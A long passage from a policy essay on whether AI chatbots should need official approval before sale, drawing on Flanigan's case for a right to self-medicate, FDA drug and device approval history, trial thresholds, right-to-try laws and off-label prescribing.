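Flanigan argues that experts should advise competent adults and stop there. She begins with two diabetics. Debbie's doctor recommends insulin, but Debbie dislikes the schedule and decides to rely on diet and exercise. The doctor may not treat her against her will. Danny's doctor recommends diet and exercise, but Danny would rather take insulin, and in Flanigan's example the law forbids him to buy it without a prescription. Both want to run a medical risk against advice. Flanigan reasons that the law should treat them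 alike:

1. A competent patient has a right to refuse treatment against medical advice.
2. The case for that right is that it improves health overall, that patients know best what matters in their own lives, and that they have authority over their own bodies.
3. Each of these reasons applies equally to taking a treatment.
4. So a competent patient has a right to take a treatment against medical advice.

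Flanigan argues that informed consent has grown into more than a right to refuse treatment. Flanigan accepts that refusal would be special if it were only a right not to be touched, since a person may refuse to join a club without having any right to be let in. But in 1957 a California court held in the *Salgo* case that doctors must also give patients the information they need to consent. Doctors now explain the alternatives too, so that patients can take an active part in choosing their treatment.

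On health, she cites the economist Sam Peltzman, who found that fatal poisonings did not fall after the United States introduced prescription requirements around 1940. Middle-income countries that enforced prescription rules had poisoning death rates 50 to 100 per cent higher than those that did not. Peltzman attributes this to people taking more risks with strong drugs once a doctor has endorsed them. This evidence is weak because, as Roberts notes, accurate poisoning figures are hard to find for countries with lax enforcement.

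Her example about knowledge is more persuasive. A student under heavy pressure might gain more from the stimulant Adderall than a rich man who has attention deficit disorder but no deadlines, yet a doctor can prescribe it only to the rich man. The student is asking whether the drug would benefit his life as a whole, while the doctor is judging its medical benefit. Surgeons already accept this distinction when they perform cosmetic operations that carry risks and have no medical benefit.

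Flanigan's third reason is respect for patients' authority over their own bodies. Patients may refuse treatment that would save their lives, and she thinks they should also be free to take a drug even when doing so is unwise.

By 2017 Flanigan had extended the argument from prescriptions to approval before sale. Adults can consent to the risks of an unapproved drug, she writes, but "no one consents to the dangers of drug regulation", which include deaths among patients waiting for a drug to be approved. Under her proposal, agency experts would still test and certify drugs, insurers could refuse to pay for uncertified ones, and the law would still punish fraud and contamination.

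The argument is strong for the man with chest pain. He may lawfully ignore the pain and go to bed, which is probably more dangerous than consulting a chatbot that misses one heart attack in a hundred. A regulator who withholds the chatbot therefore takes away the less risky of these two options. The comparison changes if he would otherwise have gone to hospital and the chatbot persuades him not to.

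### The replies

Adrienne Martin, James Stacey Taylor and Nir Eyal wrote commentaries on Flanigan's article for the *Journal of Medical Ethics*. In *The value of autonomy and the right to self-medication* (2012), Taylor argues that autonomy is the weakest of her three reasons and depends on the two that concern well-being. If he is right, Flanigan cannot appeal to rights when the evidence on patients' health contradicts her. In *Prescription requirements* (2012), Flanigan replies to the commentaries by restating her aim, to show that prescription rules involve a degree of paternalism inconsistent with medical autonomy. That will not persuade a reader who agrees with Taylor that autonomy carries little weight by itself.

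Medical ethics also treats refusing something differently from obtaining it, and in some cases few people object. Nobody may force a patient into a risky experiment, but an ethics committee may stop willing volunteers from joining one that has no scientific value, because respecting informed consent does not mean that consent is always enough.

Bateman-House thinks relying on patients' autonomy without making sure they are informed amounts to abandoning them. She describes a doctor who changes a patient's antidepressant in one sentence, without mentioning the alternatives, the cost, or the difficulty of stopping. Pharmacists could explain these things instead, but customers who can buy a drug off the shelf will mostly leave without asking, and requiring them to talk to the pharmacist would be about as burdensome as requiring a prescription.

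Klugman argues that without rigorous trials there is no information to give. He does not test his own tap water for lead because he lacks the knowledge and the equipment, and he could not try out a drug on a thousand people either. Companies already complain about the cost of trials, so he expects them to test less if testing becomes optional.

Klugman's objection is a strong argument against leaving testing to the market, but it does not justify a veto over sales. A law could require companies to test their products and publish the results, and then let adults buy what they like. Carpenter and Ezell argue that firms test thoroughly because they cannot sell otherwise. That is a practical reason to keep the power to require testing together with the power to block sales, though large enough fines might have the same effect.

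### A market with certificates and no vetoes

Roberts, who sympathises with Flanigan, imagines a town that has adopted her system. Frank wakes up with headaches, reads about teeth-grinding on a health service website, and asks the pharmacist for Valium. The pharmacist tells him that he has probably got the diagnosis wrong, that the drug will make him drowsy, and that combining it with alcohol could kill him. The pharmacist then checks whether Frank can understand this information, reason about means and ends, and explain what he hopes to achieve. The riskier the choice is by Frank's own values, the better his answers have to be. Frank passes, plans to look into other causes if the headaches last more than two or three weeks, and goes home with Valium and a helpline number. If Frank had not understood that the drug might not help, the pharmacist would have refused to sell it.

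Roberts demands more disclosure than Flanigan. As he describes her view, a manufacturer that openly says it is withholding information about risks deceives nobody, and buyers can consent to unknown risks. A chatbot disclaimer that mentions mistakes without indicating how many there are comes close to this kind of open withholding. Roberts thinks people need information about risks when they choose, in a form they understand.

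He admits he has no data because, as far as he knows, no country has tried such a system. He proposes a trial in one area for a limited time. He also concedes that pharmacists under commercial pressure might skip the conversation.

Chatbots have no equivalent of the pharmacist, so a user deals only with the company's product. The chatbot could conduct the interview itself, probably more patiently than a busy pharmacist, but the company would profit whenever a user passed. Unless someone independent designed and checked the interview, certification without a veto would protect chatbot users less well than it protects Frank.

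### How large a risk is, and whether to accept it

A safety certificate combines two judgements. The cardiology society has to find out how many heart attacks a chatbot misses and in which patients, which people who have run the tests know better than people who haven't. It also has to decide whether that number is acceptable. Medical expertise cannot settle how many unnecessary hospital visits are worth enduring to prevent one missed heart attack. Flanigan writes that officials may be medical experts but are "not experts about people's values".

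Officials may still be justified in setting some limits. Bateman-House replies that governments set speed limits and building standards for populations whose members disagree about risk. Her example from the FDA shows how an agency can take those disagreements into account. In 2015 the FDA approved the Maestro, an implant that uses electrical pulses to make obese patients feel full, even though patients in the trial had lost less weight than its target required. Before approving it, the FDA studied eligible patients and found that they would accept the device's risks for that amount of weight loss.

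Fry (2025), in *An Overview of the Risk-based Model of AI Governance*, argues that for some AI technologies nobody, including experts, can calculate how likely harm is or how severe it would be. A certifier that reports a risk level for such a technology expresses more confidence than the evidence supports.

Laux and colleagues criticize the European Commission for conflating trustworthiness with acceptable risk. Under the 2021 draft, a high-risk system would count as trustworthy once an assessment found its remaining risks "acceptable", and developers would do most of the assessments themselves. Developers know their systems better than a public authority does, but that expertise only helps them measure the risks. Earlier critics had also objected that developers have a commercial interest in finding the remaining risks acceptable. Laux and colleagues add that trustworthiness depends on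 continuing controls, communication and accountability, so a label that a developer applies before sale cannot establish it.

Their study covers the draft Act and public bodies' use of AI. The final Act still requires someone to judge the remaining risk acceptable, but does not say to whom it must be acceptable. Elected legislators made some of the value judgements themselves, for instance by banning certain uses outright. *Beyond Trustworthy AI* notes that the Act promotes trustworthy AI without setting any explicit goal for human trust.

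*How the EU AI Act Seeks to Establish an Epistemic Environment* describes the CE mark, the sign that a product meets EU rules, as a shortcut that divides the work of judging AI, so that people need not examine every system themselves. That is a sensible way to pass on a measurement. It works less well for a value judgement that the user might reject, because the mark does not show the threshold the product had to meet. A certificate could give both the measured result and the threshold, say one heart attack missed in 240 against a permitted maximum of one in 200, and users who wanted a stricter limit would know to look elsewhere.

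### Whether a chatbot's output is speech

Drugs act on the body, but a chatbot produces words, and adults generally have a right to read what they like. In *The case for treating adults as adults*, the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression (FIRE), an American free-speech group, relies on that right to argue that lawsuits blaming ChatGPT for delusions and distress in adult users should fail. FIRE argues that a chatbot is an expressive tool, like the printing press, and that courts have long refused to hold speakers liable for the psychological effects of their words on people who choose to listen, even when harm seemed foreseeable. If the lawsuits succeeded, FIRE warns, companies would have to remove anything that might upset their most vulnerable users, and chatbots would talk to every adult as if they were "on suicide watch".

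FIRE's argument is about damages awarded after release. It applies more strongly to approval before release, because American courts are more suspicious of rules that require permission to speak than of penalties imposed later.

Whether a chatbot's output counts as a product is open to dispute. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), a US appeals court refused to treat a mushroom encyclopedia as a defective product after two readers who relied on it ate poisonous mushrooms and needed liver transplants. The court contrasted the book with aeronautical charts, which other courts had treated as products because pilots use them as technical tools. A chatbot can resemble either, depending on what a person asks it to do. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida declined to hold, at that early stage of the lawsuit over Sewell Setzer's death, that Character.AI's output was speech.

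In *Free to Speak, Not to Listen* (Blog of the APA, 2026), the philosopher Étienne Brown asks whose rights a safety rule would violate. Chatbots probably have no moral rights, since they seem to lack consciousness, though Brown notes that this is disputed. Companies may have some. The US Supreme Court held in *Moody v. NetChoice* that social media platforms make expressive choices when they moderate content, and Brown thinks that training a chatbot to send suicidal users to a professional is at least as expressive. But Brown doubts that users see such rules as a message from anyone. Users have the clearest claim, because their freedom of expression includes a right to seek and receive information.

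That right could count for or against banning chatbots that fail safety tests. Brown adopts the philosopher Rubén Marciel's idea that the right protects citizens' interest in being well informed and in having well-informed fellow citizens. If leaving the exchange of ideas alone serves that interest best, a ban violates the right. If the interest requires governments to improve the information people get, the right may require a ban. Brown does not choose between these readings, and accepts that safety could sometimes outweigh the right anyway.

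FIRE's case is strongest for conversations about politics, religion or how to live, where a certifier has no correct answer to test against. It is much weaker for the man with chest pain, who wants a true answer about his heart. A regulator can test how often a medical tool is wrong without judging anyone's ideas.

### Conditions for replacing consent

These arguments justify replacing an adult's consent with a compulsory certificate only if all of the following hold:

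1. The risk falls on people who have not accepted it, or the users cannot make an informed and competent choice. The harm argument supplies the first ground. Soft paternalism supplies the second, and the lemons argument explains why users may lack the information.
2. The certifier can measure the risk in the use at issue better than the people it decides for. This follows from Raz's requirement that people do better by following an authority, and from Klugman's point about testing.
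3. The limit on acceptable risk reflects the aims of the people who bear the risk, and they have a say in it. Raz's third condition requires the former. Flanigan's point about values and the democratic objection to Raz support the latter.
4. Choosing well is more important in this matter than choosing for oneself. This is Raz's second condition, and Flanigan's argument about the body and FIRE's about speech both mark out areas where it may fail.
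5. A warning, a voluntary seal or a competence check would not be enough. The principle of the least restrictive alternative requires this, and Flanigan and Roberts show how much the milder measures might achieve.
6. The public can find out whether the certifier meets the other conditions, as Raz's demand that authority be knowable implies.

A hospital may use software that checks brain scans for signs of a stroke and alerts a specialist. The hospital chose the software, and the patient may be unable to speak, so the patient has not agreed to its use and a warning would be useless. Evaluators can test the software on thousands of past scans with confirmed diagnoses. Nearly every patient wants it to miss as few strokes as possible. It is harder to decide how many false alarms to tolerate, because a specialist called to one may keep other patients waiting. That is a value judgment, and doctors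 should not make it alone. Hardly anyone would consider the choice of scanning software a personal matter, and a patient who is able to decide can still refuse the treatment that follows. A regulator may therefore require certification, provided that it publishes the test results and the threshold.

A companion chatbot for adults fails several of the conditions. The main risk is to the user, who may understand it well at the start, although dependence can weaken their later choices. Evaluators have no confirmed diagnosis to test against, and some of the harm develops over months and varies from person to person. People also disagree about what counts as harm. Some users would see time with the chatbot as relief from loneliness, while others would see it as time lost with friends. Choosing whom or what to confide in is a very personal decision, and much of the product is conversation that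 FIRE would rightly defend.

So a regulator should not make adults wait for official approval of companions in general. It has a better case for requiring tests of particular functions, such as whether the chatbot recognises a suicidal user and gives a crisis line number, or whether it lets people delete their accounts without pleading with them to stay. Flanigan's proposal for addictive drugs suggests a milder measure for users who fear dependence. She would let people sign up in advance to a programme that stops them from buying, just as some casinos already turn away gamblers who have asked to be kept out.

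## How drug approval overrides patient choice

The drug approval system that Marcus and Hinton cite as a model for AI starts to limit patients' choices long before a drug reaches the market. It removes some choices and gives others to doctors.

### From the laboratory to the pharmacy

A company first studies a promising molecule in the laboratory and in animals. It must then send the FDA the results and a detailed plan for testing the drug in people. The agency's drug centre received over 3,000 of these investigational new drug applications (INDs) in 2025, according to the FDA's *Advancing Health Through Innovation*. Until the FDA lets the tests begin, the company may not give the drug even to a fully informed volunteer.

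Drugs are tested on people in three phases. According to Carpenter and Ezell, Phase I tests for basic toxicity in people who don't have the disease, and Phases II and III test safety and effectiveness in people who do. Joining a trial is voluntary and requires informed consent, but patients cannot insist on a place. Those who get in usually cannot choose the new drug, because randomised trials assign volunteers by chance to either the drug or a comparison group, which receives a placebo or the existing treatment. The FDA can change or stop a trial at any point, whatever the volunteers want.

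If the results look good, the company files a new drug application. *The Politics of Policy Analysis* (Seidman, 1977) reports that the drug company Parke-Davis submitted 27 pages for an epinephrine preparation in 1938 and about 72,000 pages, in 167 volumes, for the anaesthetic ketamine in 1968. The FDA reads the application and decides whether the company may sell the drug. If the FDA refuses, patients who would have accepted the risk cannot buy the drug.

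In April 2026 the FDA declined to approve RP1, an immunotherapy for advanced melanoma, because it found the evidence of effectiveness insufficient and had concerns about the trial's design. In *Patients Have a Right To Try. Why Can't They Use It?*, Singer (2026) argues, as Flanigan does, that patients should decide which risks to accept, and proposes replacing the FDA's veto with competing certifiers. But the dispute was also about whether the trial showed that RP1 works, a factual question that desperation does not help anyone judge.

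An approval covers an indication, meaning a disease and often a type of patient. The label states the indication, the dose and the known side effects, and the company may promote the drug only for that indication. Patients get better information about the approved use and can still turn the drug down. For many drugs they also need a prescription. If one doctor refuses to write it, the patient can ask another, which is easier than getting around the FDA.

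### Two disasters and two laws

Before 1938, Americans could buy almost any drug except narcotics without a prescription, according to a history by the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank that wants to end the FDA's power over prescriptions. In that period, the S. E. Massengill Company sold a liquid form of the antimicrobial sulfanilamide, dissolved in a close chemical relative of antifreeze. It killed 105 people, 34 of them children. The FDA could punish the company only for calling the product an "elixir", a term reserved for solutions in alcohol.

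Congress responded with the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938, which required companies to submit evidence of safety before they sold a new drug. If the FDA did not act within 60 days, the company could sell the drug. The bill's supporters had promised that it would make self-medication safer without restricting it. But the FDA used the law to require prescriptions for some drugs, and Congress confirmed that power in 1951.

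Thalidomide, a sedative sold in Europe, caused severe deformities in babies whose mothers took it early in pregnancy. Frances Kelsey, a medical officer at the FDA, kept it off the American market under the 1938 law because she considered the testing inadequate. But companies needed no permission to test drugs on people. Seidman reports that doctors received more than 2.5 million "experimental" thalidomide tablets and gave the drug to about 20,000 patients, of whom 624 were reported as pregnant. Ten deformed babies were born to women who had taken these tablets. The doctors had no legal duty to tell patients that the drug was experimental.

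These women had neither a regulator's protection nor the chance to give informed consent. The Kefauver-Harris amendments of 1962 provided both by requiring companies to get the FDA's permission and the subjects' consent before testing a drug on people. Under the amendments, the FDA's silence also no longer counted as approval.

The amendments also required companies to prove that a drug works, a requirement that had little to do with thalidomide. *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (Peltzman, 1973) traces it to Senate hearings, begun in 1959, on expensive new drugs of doubtful value. An effectiveness rule is harder to justify than a safety rule, because a useless but harmless drug may cost the buyer only money. The best reply, from Seidman, is that a patient who takes a useless drug may miss out on one that would have cured the disease.

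### One threshold for patients who disagree

No drug strong enough to be useful is perfectly safe, so the FDA should generally approve a drug when its expected benefit to the intended patients exceeds its expected harm. An FDA lawyer told Seidman that "if thalidomide cured leukemia, it would be on the market today". The agency later approved thalidomide, with strict precautions against pregnancy, for a complication of leprosy and then for multiple myeloma, a blood cancer.

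The rule includes no method for weighing one kind of benefit or harm against another. Suppose Anna and Beth have the same cancer and would each live another 12 months without treatment. A new drug has a 30 per cent chance of giving each woman 24 extra months, a 10 per cent chance of killing her almost at once, and a 60 per cent chance of having no effect. Both women understand and believe these figures.

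Anna values every month equally. Her expected benefit is 0.3 × 24 = 7.2 months and her expected harm is 0.1 × 12 = 1.2 months, so she wants the drug. Beth's first grandchild is due in the spring, and she values each of the next 12 months as much as ten later ones. Her expected benefit is still 7.2, but her expected harm is 0.1 × 12 × 10 = 12, so she would refuse the drug. A larger trial would not bring them to agree, because they already accept the same facts and differ only in how they value the months.

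A regulator has to choose one weight for those first 12 months and apply it to both patients. The drug passes if each of those months counts as less than six later months, and fails if each counts as more. A refusal overrides Anna's decision, but an approval leaves Beth free to decline, so legally the regulator restricts only people who would have taken the drug. Approval can still work against Beth. She may take it to mean that the drug is worth the risk for someone like her, when it reflects values closer to Anna's. It also gives the company less reason to pay for the larger trial a cautious patient would want.

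Real regulators don't know the true probabilities either. By chance, a trial can make a useless drug look effective or an effective one look useless. By convention, a trial's designers accept a 2.5 per cent chance that a useless drug will pass. A stricter test lets through fewer useless drugs but rejects more drugs that work. The company can avoid this by recruiting more volunteers, but that delays the drug for everyone outside the trial.

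Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019), in *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?*, looked for the threshold that would do the least total harm for each disease. An earlier version, Montazerhodjat and Lo (2015), sets out the calculation. If a drug is as likely to work as not, the expected cost of a trial and the decision that follows is:

½ × c₁ × (αN + n) + ½ × c₂ × N × (β + γn)

Here N is the number of people with the disease and n is the number of volunteers in each of the trial's two groups. The chance that a useless drug passes is α, and the chance that an effective one fails is β. A useless drug with side effects does harm c₁ to each person who takes it, and going without an effective drug does harm c₂. The last term, γn, represents the delay that extra volunteers cause. All losses are measured in health, not money.

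Montazerhodjat and Lo estimated c₂ from American data on deaths and disability, on a scale from 0 for no loss of health to 1 for death. They set c₁ at 0.07 for every drug, based on figures for harm from medical treatment in the same data. They then searched for the threshold and trial size with the lowest expected harm.

| Disease | Severity (c₂) | Useless drugs that pass (α) | Effective drugs that fail (β) | Volunteers per group |
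|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pancreatic cancer | 0.71 | 27.9% | 1.2% | 1,027 |
| Cirrhosis of the liver | 0.49 | 16.6% | 1.3% | 1,300 |
| Hypertensive heart disease | 0.27 | 8.1% | 1.5% | 1,633 |
| Diabetes | 0.05 | 1.3% | 1.8% | 2,387 |
| Prostate cancer | 0.05 | 1.2% | 1.8% | 2,414 |
| A conventional trial, for comparison | | 2.5% | 10.0% | 1,345 |

If half of 200 candidate drugs for pancreatic cancer work, conventional trials would pass two or three of the useless drugs and reject ten of the effective ones. The trials that Montazerhodjat and Lo recommend would pass 28 useless drugs and reject about one effective drug. By their figures, each useless drug passed does 0.07 units of harm per patient and each effective drug rejected does 0.71, so the errors in the conventional trials do about 7.3 units of harm per patient, and those in the recommended trials about 2.8. For prostate cancer, however,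 the conventional test is slightly too lenient, and the best trial is much larger.

The final 2019 paper puts the best threshold at 23.9 to 27.8 per cent for pancreatic cancer and 1.2 to 1.5 per cent for prostate cancer. These numbers depend heavily on the assumptions. Some cancer drugs do far more harm than the assumed 0.07, and the best threshold is stricter if fewer than half of the candidates work. The direction of the result is more reliable than the exact percentages, because a dying patient with no other treatment has less to lose from a useless drug and more to gain from a good one. But the method sets one threshold for each disease, so Anna and Beth would still get the same answer.

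Companies may prefer a fixed threshold. In January 2026 the FDA issued draft guidance for drugs and vaccines on Bayesian methods, which combine a trial's results with earlier evidence. *FDA guidance on Bayesian clinical trials* (2026) explains that drug developers want such guidance because trials are expensive and slow, and they want to know the rules before starting one.

### What the 1962 law cost

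American companies introduced an average of 41.5 drugs with a new active ingredient each year from 1951 to 1962, and 16.1 a year from 1963 to 1970. To estimate how much of the fall was due to the 1962 amendments, Peltzman used data from 1948 to 1962 to build a model that predicted the number of new drugs from the size of the prescription market, spending on doctors and the number of drugs already available. It predicted about 41 new drugs a year after 1962, so he attributed the whole decline to the amendments. Fifteen years of data is too little for such a firm conclusion, but a comparison with Britain supports it. The United States introduced 13% more new drugs than Britain in 1960–61 and 48% fewer in 1966–71.

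Having fewer new drugs would help patients if the missing ones were useless. Peltzman reasoned that if companies had been misleading doctors before 1962, demand for a new drug would have fallen as doctors learned that it didn't work as claimed. He compared demand soon after launch with demand four years later and found little difference. By his estimate, as Seidman reports it, the 1962 amendments saved patients about $100 million a year on ineffective drugs but cost them $300 million to $400 million through lost drugs and information, and another $50 million through weaker competition. Peltzman estimated that the net loss was equivalent to a 5 to 10 per cent tax on drug purchases.

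Peltzman's argument is weakest in assuming that doctors learn which drugs work. Seidman doubts that they learn much from experience without large controlled experiments, and says they typically rely on what the manufacturer tells them. If he is right, steady demand for a drug could mean either that it worked or that doctors hadn't noticed it didn't. Peltzman partly answers this objection by using expert ratings of drugs instead of doctors' buying habits, and his conclusion stayed the same.

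His analysis of safety was less certain. Reason's *Trends* (1973) reports that he compared delaying an important drug, such as streptomycin for tuberculosis, which would cost about $1 billion, with preventing a disaster like thalidomide, which would be worth about $100 million. He judged such a delay at least as likely as the averted disaster. Seidman calls this analysis highly speculative because nobody knows how many disasters or breakthroughs to expect, or what price to put on death and disease.

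The AI Now Institute (2024), which favours stronger checks on AI before release, credits the FDA with turning a trade full of "snake oil salesmen" into a market that draws people to the United States for its drugs. Peltzman's figures for the first years after 1962 could not measure trust that took decades to build. But AI Now is interpreting history and does not estimate how much that trust is worth.

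Opponents of an FDA for AI often measure the harm of delay in lives lost. *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* gives the example of propranolol, a beta blocker that the FDA approved in 1968, three years after it became available in Europe. According to the essay, the agency did not approve it for high blood pressure and angina until 1978. The essay attributes thousands of deaths a year to beta-blocker delays and tens of thousands per decade to FDA delays in general. It credits the first figure to unnamed experts and gives no method for either. The figures are also hard to reconcile, because thousands of deaths a year from beta-blocker delays alone would add up to tens of thousands in a decade. In addition, American doctors could prescribe propranolol for high blood pressure from 1968, although its maker could not promote it for that use. A sound estimate would have to account for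 those prescriptions and subtract the deaths that the same caution prevented by keeping dangerous drugs off the market.

The essay is more convincing about officials' incentives. The public blames officials when an approved drug kills people, but rarely when people die waiting for a drug. Officials who want to avoid blame will therefore tend to set a stricter threshold than patients would choose.

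More recent economic research also finds large gains from faster approval. *Assessing the Safety and Efficacy of the FDA* estimates that laws funding faster reviews through fees on drug companies were worth $5 billion to $19 billion to consumers and $11 billion to $13 billion to producers. *Peltzman Revisited* finds "unprecedented net benefits" from the accelerated approval of vaccines in 2020. In both cases the FDA kept its veto but made decisions faster, so these results support speeding up approval more than abolishing it.

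### Exceptions for people who cannot wait

Accelerated approval lets the FDA approve a drug for a serious condition based on an early sign of benefit, such as a shrinking tumour, before anyone knows whether it helps patients live longer. Patients can then choose a drug whose benefit is less certain, but companies do not always finish the studies meant to confirm it. Montazerhodjat and Lo found nothing in the published descriptions of this and other expedited programmes to suggest that they use a more lenient statistical threshold.

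Expanded access, also called compassionate use, lets a patient take an unapproved drug outside a trial. The patient must have a serious or life-threatening condition and no satisfactory alternative. AGG's *Let It Grow* explains that the FDA also decides whether the potential benefit justifies the risk, so the patient's consent is required but not enough.

The FDA rarely refuses a request to give a single patient an unapproved drug. FactCheck.org's *No Evidence for Trump's Right to Try Claim* (2026) reports that the agency allowed 17,806 of 17,964 such requests, or 99 per cent, in the fiscal years 2019 to 2023. More than half came in 2020, the first year of the pandemic. Without that year, the FDA's *Expanded Access (Compassionate Use) Submission Data* gives an approval rate of 98.7 per cent on about 2,200 requests a year. These figures leave out patients whose doctors never applied or whose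 drug company refused to supply the drug. Peter Lurie, a former FDA official, told FactCheck.org that companies are far more likely to refuse than the agency is.

That helps to explain why right-to-try laws have had so little effect. A 2018 federal law lets patients with a life-threatening condition take an unapproved drug without asking the FDA, if they have exhausted the approved treatments and cannot join a trial. The FDA's *Right to Try Annual Reporting Summary* lists 12 drugs used under the law through 2022, four in 2023 and five in 2024. The agency does not publish how many patients took them. President Trump has said that the law saved thousands of lives, but the White House gave FactCheck.org no evidence for this. In a survey of 238 community oncologists, 46 per cent had tried to use expanded access and 14 per cent right to try.

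The 2018 law removed the FDA's veto but did not require anyone to supply the drug. Bateman-House, the bioethicist who debated Flanigan, says that large companies hoping for approval have no incentive to avoid the agency. They also benefit from its advice, because the FDA can see confidential data from other trials and can require a safer treatment plan. Singer, who supported the law, agrees that the law has failed, but he blames the FDA's remaining veto over final approval, because companies fear that a bad outcome could count against them. He and Bateman-House both think the campaign made more people aware of expanded access.

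Some politicians want to go further. Andy Biggs, a Republican congressman, introduced a bill in June 2026 on treatments made for an individual patient. According to Rossmann's *Biggs Introduces Right to Try Bill* (2026), it would also cover severely debilitating diseases. Montana has opened its market to experimental treatments for people without a terminal diagnosis, and MATR's *First experimental drug approved under Montana's new, controversial right-to-try law* (2026) reported the first approval in September. Companies there must still go through a review board, so even this law does not rely on consent alone.

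### Off-label prescribing

Far more patients take unapproved treatments through ordinary prescriptions. Once a drug is on sale, a doctor may prescribe it for any condition, including those the FDA never considered. The drug's manufacturer may not promote these "off-label" uses (Dartmouth, 2006).

*Off-label Prescribing Among Office-Based Physicians* (Radley, Finkelstein and Stafford, 2006) used a survey in which 3,500 American doctors recorded what they prescribed and why. In 2001, 21 per cent of all uses of 160 common drugs were off-label, and 73 per cent of those had little or no scientific support. Support was weakest for psychiatric drugs. The AHRQ, a US health research agency, reports that only 4 per cent of their off-label use had strong evidence behind it.

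*Prevalence and relationship with health of off-label and contraindicated drug use* (Blankart and Lichtenberg, 2025) compared 1.6 million prescriptions from 2016 to 2021 with the conditions that patients' households reported. It classed 25 per cent of the prescriptions as off-label, counting a prescription as on-label if the patient had any condition for which the FDA had approved the drug, even if the doctor prescribed it for something else. When the study considered only the condition linked to each prescription, the off-label share rose to more than 43 per cent.

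Some drugs are now prescribed mostly off-label, meaning for uses the FDA has not approved. The FDA approved trazodone for depression in 1981, but doctors often prescribe it for insomnia and anxiety. Kadiyala, Chenoweth and Watanabe (2025), in *Off-label policy through the lens of trazodone usage and spending*, estimate that at least 85 per cent of about 24 million American trazodone prescriptions in 2019 were off-label. Off-label treatment is also routine for children and cancer patients. *Influence of data disclosures on physician decisions about off-label uses* cites estimates that 62 per cent of children's outpatient visits lead to an off-label prescription and that 50 to 75 per cent of cancer therapies are used off-label.

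The risk of off-label prescribing seems to depend more on the evidence for the use than on the label. *Association of Off-label Drug Use and Adverse Drug Events* (Eguale et al., 2016) followed 46,021 patients in Quebec. After adjusting for differences between patients and drugs, it found that harmful reactions were 54 per cent more frequent when doctors prescribed off-label without strong evidence than when they followed the label. With strong evidence, the rate was only 10 per cent higher, which could be due to chance. That group was small, however. The HMP Global Learning Network reports that 81 per cent of the off-label prescriptions lacked strong evidence, and the results for the rest are compatible with an increase of up to 38 per cent.

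Off-label prescribing gives patients back some of the choice that approval takes away, but only if a doctor agrees. The doctor can examine the patient, check what else they are taking, adjust the dose and stop the treatment if it goes wrong. A doctor who prescribes recklessly can be sued or lose their licence. The FDA can approve a drug for one use without restricting doctors to that use because it relies on this supervision. Carpenter and Ezell count doctors' professional standards among the conditions that make drug approval workable.

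Doctors are an imperfect safeguard. *Patient-reported Outcomes as a Source of Evidence in Off-Label Prescribing* points out that a single doctor may see too few cases to tell a real effect from a placebo effect or natural recovery, which may be one reason so many unsupported uses survive. But the doctor at least knows who is taking the drug and why. When the man with chest pain consults a general assistant, he may also be using a product for a purpose nobody has tested, but no licensed professional has chosen that use for him or will see him again if it goes badly.

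## How medical devices are certified for a stated use

Device law, like drug law, ties permission to a stated use. For software, the stated use also decides whether the product needs permission at all.

### The claim that makes software a device

Under US law, a device is a product "intended for use in the diagnosis of disease or other conditions", or in their treatment or prevention. The EU applies much the same test, based on what the manufacturer intends (Freyer, Wiest and Gilbert, 2025, *Policing the Boundary Between Responsible and Irresponsible Placing on the Market*). The FDA's *General Wellness* (2026) gives the example of an app that tracks sleep, work and exercise. The app is a wellness product if the company says that these habits may help people live well with anxiety, but a device if the company says that the app helps treat an anxiety disorder.

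An app that claims a medical purpose can count as a medical device even if it carries a disclaimer. Freyer and colleagues examined Health Tracker: BP Monitor, a phone app with more than five million downloads. It opens with a notice that it is no substitute for professional advice, then offers an "AI Doctor" that introduces itself as a cardiologist or another specialist and suggests diagnoses. When the researchers described chest pain that got worse on the stairs, the app recommended an appointment with a cardiologist, but physicians who assessed the answer said the user needed immediate care. Freyer and colleagues conclude that the app is a medical device because of its claimed purpose, yet no regulator in the EU or the United States had authorised it.

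Congress narrowed the American definition of a medical device in 2016. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026) lists the software that Congress excluded: programs for hospital administration, healthy living, patient records, and storing or displaying certain data, along with some software that advises clinicians.

### Three American routes to market

The FDA sorts devices into class I (low risk), class II (moderate) and class III (high). Makers of devices in every class must register with the agency, run a quality system and report harmful events. Most class I devices go on sale without FDA review. The others generally take one of three routes to market.

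The most common FDA route to market is the 510(k), named after a section of the law. The company shows that its product is "substantially equivalent" to a device already lawfully on sale, known as the predicate, in its intended use, technology and test performance. The law does not normally require a trial in patients. The FDA compares the new device with the predicate and need not assess whether either improves anyone's health. The predicate may itself have reached the market by comparison with an older device. Windecker, Baj and colleagues (2025) report in *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* that a company may even use a predicate that its maker has voluntarily recalled.

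A new type of device with low or moderate risk has no predicate, so its maker uses the De Novo route. The maker must show that the device's likely benefits outweigh its risks for the stated use. If the FDA agrees, it creates a new category and writes "special controls", the testing and labelling requirements for every product in that category. Later products can use the 510(k) route, with the first device as their predicate.

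Class III devices need premarket approval, the device process most similar to drug approval. The company must produce clinical evidence that its own device is safe and effective, even if it closely resembles other devices.

None of these routes requires an outside laboratory to repeat the company's tests. The company designs the studies, pays for them and reports the results, and only the review is independent. The FDA does not always have to do this review itself. About half of the 903 AI devices that Windecker and colleagues examined were eligible for review by a private body that the agency had accredited.

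### The European route

The EU's Medical Device Regulation of 2017 sorts devices into four classes: I, IIa, IIb and III. Software that informs diagnosis or treatment is generally in class IIa. It is in class IIb if a wrong decision could seriously worsen someone's health, and in class III if a wrong decision could cause death or irreversible harm. Makers of most class I devices declare themselves that their devices meet the rules. For the higher classes, the company hires a notified body, an independent organisation designated by an EU state. The notified body audits the company's quality system, reviews its technical file and clinical evaluation, and issues a certificate. The company can then put the CE mark on its product.

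A European maker must present a clinical evaluation, where an American one might need only a comparison with a predicate. The evaluation can rest on published literature or on data from an equivalent device, so it doesn't always require a new trial. A European certificate lasts five years at most, while a 510(k) clearance has no end date. But the company chooses and pays its European reviewer, whose work is harder for outsiders to check than the FDA's. Windecker and colleagues note that Europe has no dedicated public list of AI devices, which is why nearly all the statistics on them are American.

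The two systems also differ on language models. In 2025, Prof Valmed, which searches a curated database of guidelines and research, became the first language model to get a CE mark, as a class IIb device, according to *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism?*. As of June 2026, the Congressional Research Service had found no sign that the FDA had authorised any device built on generative AI, and in August the FDA was still asking for comments on how to regulate such devices.

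### From a claim about strokes to a clearance

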